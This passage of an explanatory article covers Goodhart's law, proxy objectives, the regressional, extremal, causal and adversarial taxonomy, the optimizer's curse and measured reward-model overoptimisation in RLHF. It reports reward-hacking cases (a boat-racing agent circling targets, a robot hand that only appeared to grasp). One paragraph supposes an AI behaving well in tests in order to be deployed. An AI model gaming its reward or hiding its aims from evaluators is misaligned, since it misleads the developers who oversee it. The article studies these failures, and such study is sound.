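# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives: why optimising a fixed objective can miss what its designers wanted

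## What is a proxy objective?

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that people or machines optimise in place of what they or their designers want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to what is wanted once somebody optimises it. The law began as a remark about monetary policy, and AI researchers now apply it to systems that learn by maximising a score.

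Suppose a university department wants research that adds to knowledge. Nobody can measure that directly at the end of the year, so the head of department counts publications and promotes those who publish most. In the first year the count is a decent guide, because people who do a lot of good research also tend to publish a lot. Then the staff adjust. Some split one study into three papers, and others drop a risky four-year project for one that is certain to produce something by spring. The count goes up, but the department's research may well add less to knowledge than before.

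The department's *true objective* is research that adds to knowledge. A true objective is whatever a system's designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The publication count is the *proxy objective*. It is also a *fixed objective*, because the head set it in advance and the promotion rule stays the same even if people later learn more about what the department wanted. If the head read the papers each year and changed the rule when the lists filled up with fragments, the objective would still be a proxy but no longer fixed.

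*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. A committee that hires the applicant with the longest publication list applies much more of it when choosing among five hundred applicants than among five. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the importance of the whole problem depends on the amount of optimisation pressure, which is why they think it is especially critical for AI. They use *Goodhart effect* for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, though the term is also used more loosely when the relationship only weakens. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the pressure is so high that each further gain in a department's publication count lowers the value of its research. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly on a reward by exploiting its flaws, without doing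 what the designers wanted. Splitting one study into three papers is a mild human example.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract to show why designers don't simply reward the true objective. An ideal contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because the drafters cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Designers of AI systems leave gaps for the same reasons, except that unsolved learning problems replace unverifiable terms. Some gaps are even sensible, since the parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. On this account, even a careful designer will write an incomplete objective.

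Comparing a proxy with a true objective assumes that a definite true objective exists. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that both Goodhart and Campbell (whose version of the law is discussed below) made this assumption, and that it can fail. If the members of a committee want different things from a university, the committee may have no coherent goal for any measure to track. Most of the theory of proxies still treats the true objective as a single, well-defined function.

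### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with nominal incomes (incomes in current prices) and made it their target. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post written as if by the British economist Charles Goodhart, acknowledges that the oil shock and the property crash would have disturbed them anyway. But the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

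Goodhart concluded at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In monetary policy, according to a reference work quoted by McIntyre (2000), this happens because financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial assets, so a limit on one kind of money pushes business into another kind that the limit does not cover. *Goodhart's law* adds that the authorities also have an incentive to show that they have met a target, and may ignore it when they see others manipulating the figures.

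The blog post describes the sentence as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. Goodhart also called it "throwaway" in an interview that Radix UK's *Big data* reports. Economists had a related but more developed idea in the Lucas critique, which holds that changing the rules changes how the people under them behave, so relationships estimated under the old rules stop being reliable.

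The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern (1997) was writing about the auditing of British universities, following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Her rewording made the idea easier to apply in other fields, and it also made the claim stronger. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to" collapse under pressure, whereas in Strathern's version a measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target, however gently anyone pursues it.

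Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, probably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Test scores were one of Campbell's examples. They are informative about a school under normal teaching, but much less so once the teaching aims to raise them. Campbell noted that the teaching itself also gets worse. Manheim distinguishes Campbell's cases, in which people exploit the metric, from Goodhart's, in which an inference fails when the rules change.

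Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of Kerr's examples was universities, where society hopes professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research and publication. The reward is for the wrong thing from the start and people respond sensibly to it, so the problem can arise without any statistical relationship breaking down.

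Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the case in which a machine does the optimising. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A second example is a machine that learns military strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

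Wiener's warning applies when people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably for them to gather the information they would need. Later retellings often drop this condition. In that situation, Wiener argued, we had better be sure that we have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". There are therefore two ways to avoid a failure like the bottle factory's: state the purpose correctly, or keep the ability to notice and correct a mistake. Stating the purpose correctly is hard, and much of the later work on uncertain objectives is about how to build a machine that leaves room for correction.

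AI researchers mostly cite Goodhart but quote Strathern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) and *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) both open with Strathern's sentence as a famous adage from policy-making. The mathematical work that follows the quotation is usually more careful. Majka and colleagues describe recent efforts to separate cases in which optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those in which it does harm, a distinction Strathern's wording does not allow. Manheim and Garrabrant, expanding on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can make a proxy diverge from its goal, and note that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

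The meaning has also shifted in the move from economics to AI. In economics, somebody usually games the measure. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) keeps that older sense. It models a prediction system that is trained on unmanipulated data and then applied to people who alter their own data, at a cost, to get a more favourable prediction. In most AI research, nobody has to game the measure, because the pressure on it comes from the learning algorithm's search for high scores.

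### Terms from machine learning and decision theory

A *reward function* assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$ of the world. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that says what a system does in each situation, in general by giving each available action a probability. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error: the algorithm lets the policy act, observes the rewards, and adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

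$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula refers to what the designers wanted, except through $R$.

For a chatbot, nobody can write down an $R$ that picks out good answers. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to predict them and whose output then serves as the reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the whole procedure. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit the reward model $r$ to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high $r$. A common assumption in the fitting step is that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

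$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

so that a lead of one point in reward corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. RLHF thus stacks one proxy on another. The judgements stand in for what people want, and the reward model stands in for the judgements. If the developers then hold the reward model constant while the policy trains, it is a fixed objective in the sense above.

Training usually starts from a *base policy* $\pi_0$, such as a language model before any reinforcement learning. *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy has moved from it:

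$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

If the base policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the new policy gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the policies agree and large when the new policy favours outputs that the base policy almost never produces. Researchers often use it to gauge optimisation pressure.

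The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Bayesian updating* revises those probabilities in light of new evidence. It multiplies the *prior* probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*.

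A small invented example joins the two. Suppose a program helps the head of department to plan publications, and gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that the head wants many papers, and that the head wants strong ones. Splitting a study is worth 4 if the head wants many papers and −1 if the head wants strong ones. Publishing it whole is worth 1 either way. Splitting has an expected utility of 1.5, so the program recommends splitting. The head refuses. A head who wanted many papers would refuse such a plan one time in ten, say, and a head who wanted strong papers eight times in ten. The posterior probability that the head wants strong papers is then

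$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{8}{9}.$$

The expected utility of splitting falls to about −0.44, and the program changes its advice.

If the program instead starts out certain that the head wants many papers, it gives the other hypothesis a prior of zero. Bayesian updating multiplies that prior by another number, so the posterior stays at zero after any number of refusals, and the program keeps recommending the split. In Bayesian terms, a system with a fixed objective has this same certainty, so it can't use evidence about what people want, however much there is.

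### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal

A trained system can pursue the wrong thing for two reasons. The designers may have specified the wrong objective, as in the bottle factory. Or they may have specified the right one, but training still produced a system that pursues something else.

The second case could arise in a video game whose designers want the player character to collect a coin, and reward exactly that. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end, so the system earns the same reward whether it learns to fetch the coin or to run to the right. If the designers then move the coin to the middle, the trained system may run straight past it, even though the reward function was correct throughout. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, or a failure of *inner alignment*. They call the first case *reward misspecification*, or a failure of *outer alignment*.

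A rough way to tell whether a failure comes from the objective or from what the system learned is to score the bad behaviour on the objective as the designers wrote it. The bottle factory scores highly while it ruins its owner, which suggests a fault in the objective. The runner who misses the coin scores nothing, which suggests that the system learned the wrong thing, although the test cannot rule out plain incompetence. The distinction is slightly less clear in RLHF, because the objective is itself trained. But the reward model serves as the specified objective for the policy trained against it, so a policy that exploits the reward model's errors is the same kind of failure as the bottle factory.

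Goodhart's law is about the first failure. Solving it completely would not fix the runner's problem, because a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

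## In what ways does a proxy part from the goal?

A proxy can diverge from the true objective for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Garrabrant sorted these reasons into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant then gave each kind a small formal model and split most of them into sub-types.

In their models, a *regulator* wants states of the world with a high true value but can only see a proxy score. The regulator accepts every state that scores above a threshold, so a higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. This is pure selection, because the regulator only picks among existing states. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects arise when the regulator intervenes, changing the world to move the score. Adversarial effects need a second party with its own goals.

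Suppose a basketball coach uses height as a proxy for ability. The coach can select on height by picking the tallest people in a crowd, or intervene on it by giving the team thick-soled shoes. A second party can also manipulate the proxy, for example when a player lies about being two metres tall.

### Selecting for luck

Regressional effects occur because a candidate can get a high score by being good or by being lucky. Let $V$ be the candidate's true value, $X$ an error that has nothing to do with $V$, and

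$$U = V + X$$

the proxy score. Choosing a candidate with a high $U$ favours a high $V$, but it also favours a high $X$. The chosen candidate will therefore tend to be worse than the score suggests.

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). They then contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it:

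$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

The proxy score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 therefore scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6 on average, and has a true value of about 2.3. The highest true value among the candidates is about 3.2, but the candidate who has it usually doesn't have the highest proxy score.

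The same arithmetic for other numbers of candidates shows what extra optimisation pressure buys:

| Candidates | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A regulator who searches through a million candidates instead of ten ends up with about three times the true value, though the gap between the score and the true value also grows. Because more searching always helps, this is the mildest of the four effects, at least when errors are normally distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the result of strong optimisation depends on how common very large errors are.

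This effect is also the hardest to avoid. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental one, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. *New paper*, a summary Garrabrant wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, uses basketball as an example. Height helps in basketball, but the best player was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

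In AI, the same thing happens when a laboratory trains many variants of a model and keeps the one with the highest score on a small test. The winner is probably good, but it probably had some luck with the questions too. A larger or more precise test reduces the error. A second test with fresh questions gives an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is, because luck on the first test doesn't carry over. But if the laboratory runs the second test only on the winner, it won't find out whether it should have kept a different variant.

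### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate, which then turns out to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people should expect this even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average before anyone chooses.

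The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three alternatives are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an executive who takes it at face value will be disappointed by that much on average. With thirty such alternatives, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

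The curse weakens as the alternatives' true values get further apart. If the three true values lie one unit apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and the analyst picks the right alternative 73% of the time. If they lie three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article, which had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one unit because of a simulation error.

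*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the optimiser expects too much from its decisions but doesn't make bad ones. This is true of the 1,000 candidates above. Anyone who knows the two variances can halve every score, and the winner's corrected score of 2.3 will be right on average. Halving keeps the scores in the same order, so the same candidate still wins.

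The choice can change when some scores have larger errors than others. Suppose that true values have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_V^2$ before anyone sees a score, and that a particular score $u$ has error variance $\sigma_X^2$. If both distributions are normal, Bayesian updating gives the expected true value

$$m + \alpha\,(u - m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}.$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every score towards the prior mean, and it pulls hardest on the scores with the largest error variance. With a standard normal prior, a score of 4 with error variance 3 has $\alpha = 1/4$ and shrinks to 1. A score of 3 with error variance 0.5 has $\alpha = 2/3$ and shrinks to 2. Someone who picks the highest original score therefore chooses the worse option.

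*The best cause will disappoint you* simulates this for charities. The programmes' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for well-studied programmes and 200 for speculative ones, which are no better on average. A donor who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring speculative programmes. The formula gives $\alpha = 0.8$ for well-studied programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high to match a well-studied one.

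Picking the highest of the corrected estimates in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* does not make that estimate too high. One reader objected that the correction just produces a new batch of estimates, and that choosing the highest of those brings back the same problem, but another reader found the answer in the article. The raw estimates are right on average for any given set of true values, whereas the corrected ones are right on average for any given set of estimates. When choosing, the analyst knows the estimates but not the true values, and the choice depends only on what the analyst knows.

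This answer assumes that the prior and the error variances are correct. If the true values in the first example had a standard deviation of 0.5 rather than 1, a score of 4 should shrink to 0.8, and halving it to 2 would leave it much too high. The spread of true values is hard to estimate when nobody observes them directly. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, makes case-by-case discounts instead of applying an explicit correction. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13. It also favours programmes with strong evidence from randomised trials.

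Organisations with a long record of similar decisions are in a better position, because they can estimate the prior from their own data. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, designed a shrinkage method for systems that process many such estimates. The winner's curse is the version of the effect known from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's worth. In simulations and in evaluations at Meta, their method removed more of the bias than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but the results suggest that an imperfect prior can still be useful.

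### Going beyond the range where the proxy worked

Shrinkage assumes that scores and true values are related in the same way at the top as everywhere else. Extremal effects occur when that assumption fails. For example, at ordinary heights, taller people tend to be better at basketball. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

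Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two sub-types. In *model insufficiency*, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplification that is only accurate in the range where somebody fitted it. An invented chatbot example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that people rate answers of up to 300 words, and that an answer of $x$ hundred words is really worth

$$x - \frac{x^2}{20}$$

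to them. Between 0 and 300 words this curve is almost a straight line. A simple reward model could fit it with $0.85x$ and never be off by more than about 0.11, which would look excellent on any test with answers of ordinary length.

Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer, because longer answers get more reward. At 1,000 words the reward is 8.5 and the answer is worth 5, the most any answer can be worth. At 2,000 words the reward has doubled to 17, but the answer is worth nothing. Lengthening answers beyond 1,000 words is overoptimisation. The small curved term that the reward model left out hardly mattered at first, but optimisation pushed the answers to lengths where it mattered most. The next section describes measured curves that rise and then fall in this way.

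In a *change of regime*, the proxy may be exactly right in the observed range, but a different process takes over beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the true value as $M + x$ for proxy scores $M$ up to some limit $a$, and as $M + y$ above it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A very high reading then goes with much more damage than earlier readings would suggest. More data from below the limit can help a designer find the missing term in the chatbot's reward model, but not $y$, which applies only above $a$.

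Limits on what is possible can have a similar effect even if the correlation is genuine. Suppose that $U$ and $V$ are positively correlated, but that only combinations within a distance $r$ of zero can exist. A moderate search for high $U$ also finds candidates with high $V$. But the highest possible $U$ is $r$, which occurs only where $V = 0$. A search through enough candidates ends up near that point.

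Designers can reduce extremal effects by collecting judgements of the kinds of output that optimisation is moving towards, such as very long answers. They can also stop optimising once the score is good, which keeps the system closer to cases where the proxy worked.

### Changing the score instead of the thing it measures

Garrabrant illustrates the causal form of Goodhart's law with a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players tend to be tall, and starts practising. Basketball skill does correlate with height, even in extreme cases, but practising doesn't make anyone taller.

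Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways an intervention can spoil a measure. All three can occur in a school that wants pupils to learn and measures their learning with test scores.

- In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets the measure directly. A teacher changes the marks after the test, and the pupils know no more than before.
- In an *intermediary intervention*, the regulator changes something that lies between the goal and the measure. Learning normally leads pupils to write correct answers, which lead to high marks. A teacher who dictates the answers produces the marks without the learning.
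- In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator changes something that affects both. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose results are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If the teacher trains that skill in everybody, scores on both tests may go up, but one test is now a worse guide to the other.

The shared cause case differs from the other two because the intervention can do some good. Suppose the goal and the measure each equal the shared cause plus an independent error, and the shared cause and the two errors each have variance 1. The correlation between goal and measure is 0.5. If the teacher brings every pupil up to the same high level of the shared cause, the correlation falls to zero. The pupils may be doing better than ever, but their scores no longer indicate which of them is doing best, so selecting further by score is pointless.

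Suppose a news app's developers want to satisfy readers. Satisfied readers open the app often, so the developers train an AI system to maximise openings. The system learns that alerts make people open the app, so it sends twenty a day. Openings go up, but readers are no more satisfied, and some are probably annoyed.

The app's developers could have found satisfied readers by searching their records for the people who opened the app most often. But getting readers to open the app more often does not make them more satisfied. To test for a causal effect before training on openings, the developers could send extra alerts to a random half of the readers and ask both halves how satisfied they are. If the alerts raise openings but not satisfaction, openings are a bad thing to maximise.

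An experiment like this helps when the designers have misunderstood what causes what. But the measure can fail even if they understand the causes perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind there and make the model inaccurate, so the regulator has to measure again after building.

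Mistakes about causes also matter when nobody intervenes. If a regulator overlooks one of a measure's causes, that cause adds error to selection. The result is a worse regressional effect or an extremal effect, rather than a causal one.

### When somebody else is optimising too

Adversarial effects involve a second party, the *agent*, whose goal differs from the regulator's. A simple example is aspiring professional basketball players who exaggerate their height. An example from machine learning is Hennessy and Goodhart's model, mentioned above, in which people alter their data to get a better prediction.

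The agent doesn't have to touch the measure at all. In a sub-type that Manheim and Garrabrant call *Campbell's law*, the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and selects in advance. They write the regulator's measure as $M_R = G_R + X$, the regulator's goal plus an error. The agent selects by

$$M_A = G_A \cdot X,$$

the agent's own goal multiplied by the same error.

Suppose an AI developer scores web pages for quality and trains a language model on the highest-scoring pages. The scoring program rates neatly formatted pages too highly, and this error is $X$. An advertiser wants the model to recommend a certain product. It writes many pages and publishes those that are both promotional and neatly formatted, so that $G_A$ and $X$ are high together. The formatting then helps to get the promotion into the training data, though it would be no use to the advertiser if the developer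 did not select pages by score. The score also becomes a worse measure of quality than it was before anyone knew about it.

Other sub-types begin with an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant name them after the *cobra effect*, a story about colonial India that they treat as doubtful history. British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them. In the model, the payment adds the regulator's measure to whatever the agent wanted already:

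$$G_A^{\text{new}} = G_A^{\text{old}} + M_R.$$

The agent then looks for another cause of the measure, such as breeding cobras, that the regulator ignored. This is a *normal* cobra effect. In a *non-causal* one, the agent selects harder on the measure without changing how it works. For example, a school that gets money for high test scores might admit only the applicants with the best past results. It would then have many pupils who were lucky in their last exam, so the incentive would make the regressional effect worse.

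A capable AI system could also be the second party. If it had its own goals and knew that developers would deploy whichever system behaved best in testing, it would have a reason to behave well in tests whatever it meant to do later. Good behaviour in testing would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour after deployment.

No general remedy for these effects is known, but regulators can reduce them by keeping the measure secret or by giving agents less to gain from a high score. Secrecy is a poor defence against very capable agents, because they can work out the measure for themselves.

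### Does the taxonomy hold up?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original proposal, argues that regressional effects are not examples of Goodhart's law. Leaving aside unusual cases like Wadlow's, a seven-foot player is still better on average than one who is 6'3". Height was always an imperfect guide, and it gets no worse among very tall people. The post says that some loss is obvious whenever people optimise something they cannot measure perfectly, and that the law should cover only failures that go beyond this.

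The example with 1,000 candidates partly supports the objection. The expected true value is half the score at every level, so a regulator who knows this rule will never be misled on average. But the correlation falls from about 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because these candidates' scores are too close together to explain much of the difference in their true values. The post mentions this kind of drop but sets it aside as a technicality. Whether this counts as a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense therefore depends on which of these two relationships one has in mind. The regressional case is still worth keeping on the list, because designers need to know how much disappointment to expect from ordinary error before they look for other causes.

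Regressional and extremal effects have been hard to tell apart in practice. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* reports that the difference can seem to be only a matter of degree, and suggests that regressional effects occur within the normal range of experience and extremal ones outside it. The models above allow a more precise test. A designer can work out the relationship between score and true value from ordinary candidates, then use it to predict the winner's true value. The loss is regressional if the prediction is right on average, and extremal if the winner is much worse than predicted, as with the chatbot answer that should have been worth 17 and was worth nothing. The test requires knowing the winner's true value, which may be impossible to find out.

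*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also finds the adversarial category too broad. The other categories describe statistical relationships, but this one describes people and their aims, and it groups together different mistakes in setting incentives. Sometimes the wrong thing earns the highest reward. In other cases the right thing does, but small steps towards it reduce the reward. The post gives the example of a tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit and 15% on the whole income above it. With a limit of 100,000, a person who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, and one who earns 101,000 keeps 85,850. Another example is an AI agent that was learning to navigate a room. It got penalties easily and rewards rarely, and it could end the attempt without a penalty by leaving the room, so it learned to leave. Both failures come from a badly shaped incentive, and calling them adversarial would not tell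 a designer what to fix.

In a reply to the post, Manheim says the joint paper had already described adversarial effects as less clear than the others. In later work, Manheim concluded that every failure involving several agents is one that could occur with a single agent, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination. The cobra breeders, for example, produced a causal effect that the authorities could in principle have produced themselves. This answers much of the objection, but it also means the adversarial kind is not a fourth alternative to the other three, so a designer has to ask both how the relationship failed and who made it fail.

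The kinds can also occur together. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a person who judges how well other people reason by how often a discussion with them ends in agreement. This proxy is sensible because good reasoning does resolve disagreements, but some of the strongest agreement will come from misunderstandings, or from people who share the same assumptions because they had the same training (regressional). If the person is a manager, some employees will pretend to agree (adversarial). The manager may start to avoid difficult questions because they take longer to settle (causal). At the extreme, the highest scores would come from ruling a small country as a dictator, or talking to an identical copy of oneself (extremal). The author had difficulty classifying the effect of power, which makes people agree even if nobody is being dishonest, and tried adversarial,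 causal and regressional before returning to adversarial.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways in which an AI benchmark stops tracking the ability it was meant to detect: developers train on public data that includes the test questions, report results selectively, and tune their systems to the raters' preferences. Training on the test questions raises the score without a matching gain in ability, which is a causal effect. Reporting only the best of many results selects for luck. Tuning to the raters can push answers into styles that the raters rarely saw when the benchmark was designed, where their approval may be less reliable. If the developers mainly want a high score to show to customers, the customers also face an adversarial effect. New, unpublished questions would remove most of the luck and the benefit of having seen the test, but they would not help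 much against a system that had learned what the raters like.

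## Does this happen in trained AI systems?

Goodhart effects occur in trained AI systems, and researchers have measured them under controlled conditions, though the early evidence was anecdotal. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm learning to land a simulated aircraft found a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the agent went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

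Such stories show that a flawed reward can fail, but not how much optimisation pressure it takes or how much of the true objective is lost. To measure these, a researcher must score both the proxy and the true objective, but designers usually use a proxy because they can't score the true objective.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this problem by choosing a true objective that a computer could score. That objective was the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they called the *gold* model. It replaced the human raters used in RLHF, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

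Gao and colleagues first used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score during training. The language model was never trained directly on the gold score, just as a chatbot is never trained directly on what people really want.

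They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. Nothing about the language model changes, so this is pure selection, like choosing the candidate with the highest score. The distance from the base policy follows directly from $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a KL divergence of about 1.4, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

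Both methods produced the same general pattern. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $R$ is the gain in gold score over the base policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score improves early on, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score changes by $\alpha$ times the square root of the KL divergence, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The second term grows faster than the first and eventually exceeds it.

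With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing the best of 10 answers improves the gold score by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000, which is less than the gain with 10. In general, overoptimisation begins past the peak, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ on the best-of-n curve and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ on the reinforcement learning curve.

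The best-of-n curve also predicted new results well. Gao and colleagues chose its form using searches of up to 1,000 answers, before they ran the searches of up to 60,000 that tested it. The reinforcement learning formula, however, has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails close to the base policy.

Larger proxy reward models did better, mainly because $\beta$ shrank smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. The size of the language model had little effect on overoptimisation, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

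KL divergence is a reasonable gauge of optimisation pressure within one method, but a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy for the same improvement or the same damage. A policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and each adds to the divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

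### Which kind of Goodhart effect is it?

More optimisation always helps when true values and errors are normally distributed, as with the 1,000 candidates, so regressional effects of that kind cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect contributed. They expect that extremal effects caused most of the decline, as optimisation moved the answers away from the reward model's training data. If so, $\beta$ mostly reflects extremal effects, and regressional effects make $\alpha$ lower than the proxy's own rise would suggest. The experiment didn't separate the causes, so this is an interpretation of the curves.

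If it is right, fresh judgements should help with one kind of loss and not the other. Suppose a developer divides the optimisation into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain becomes

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

The extra term, $\beta d \ln k$, reduces the damage that $\beta$ describes but does not change $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the formula must break down for large $k$, since it implies that making the stages ever shorter would bring unlimited improvement.

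The main limitation is that the gold model is also a proxy, since it is a reward model trained on human judgements. The experiment measures how far a small reward model differs from a large one, but not how far the large one differs from human judgements, or how far what people choose differs from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp it.

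The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may share some mistakes. If so, the proxy models would look more reliable in this experiment than they would if people did the scoring. The gold model's scores may also be unreliable for very strange answers, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape far beyond it.

### What more preference data buys

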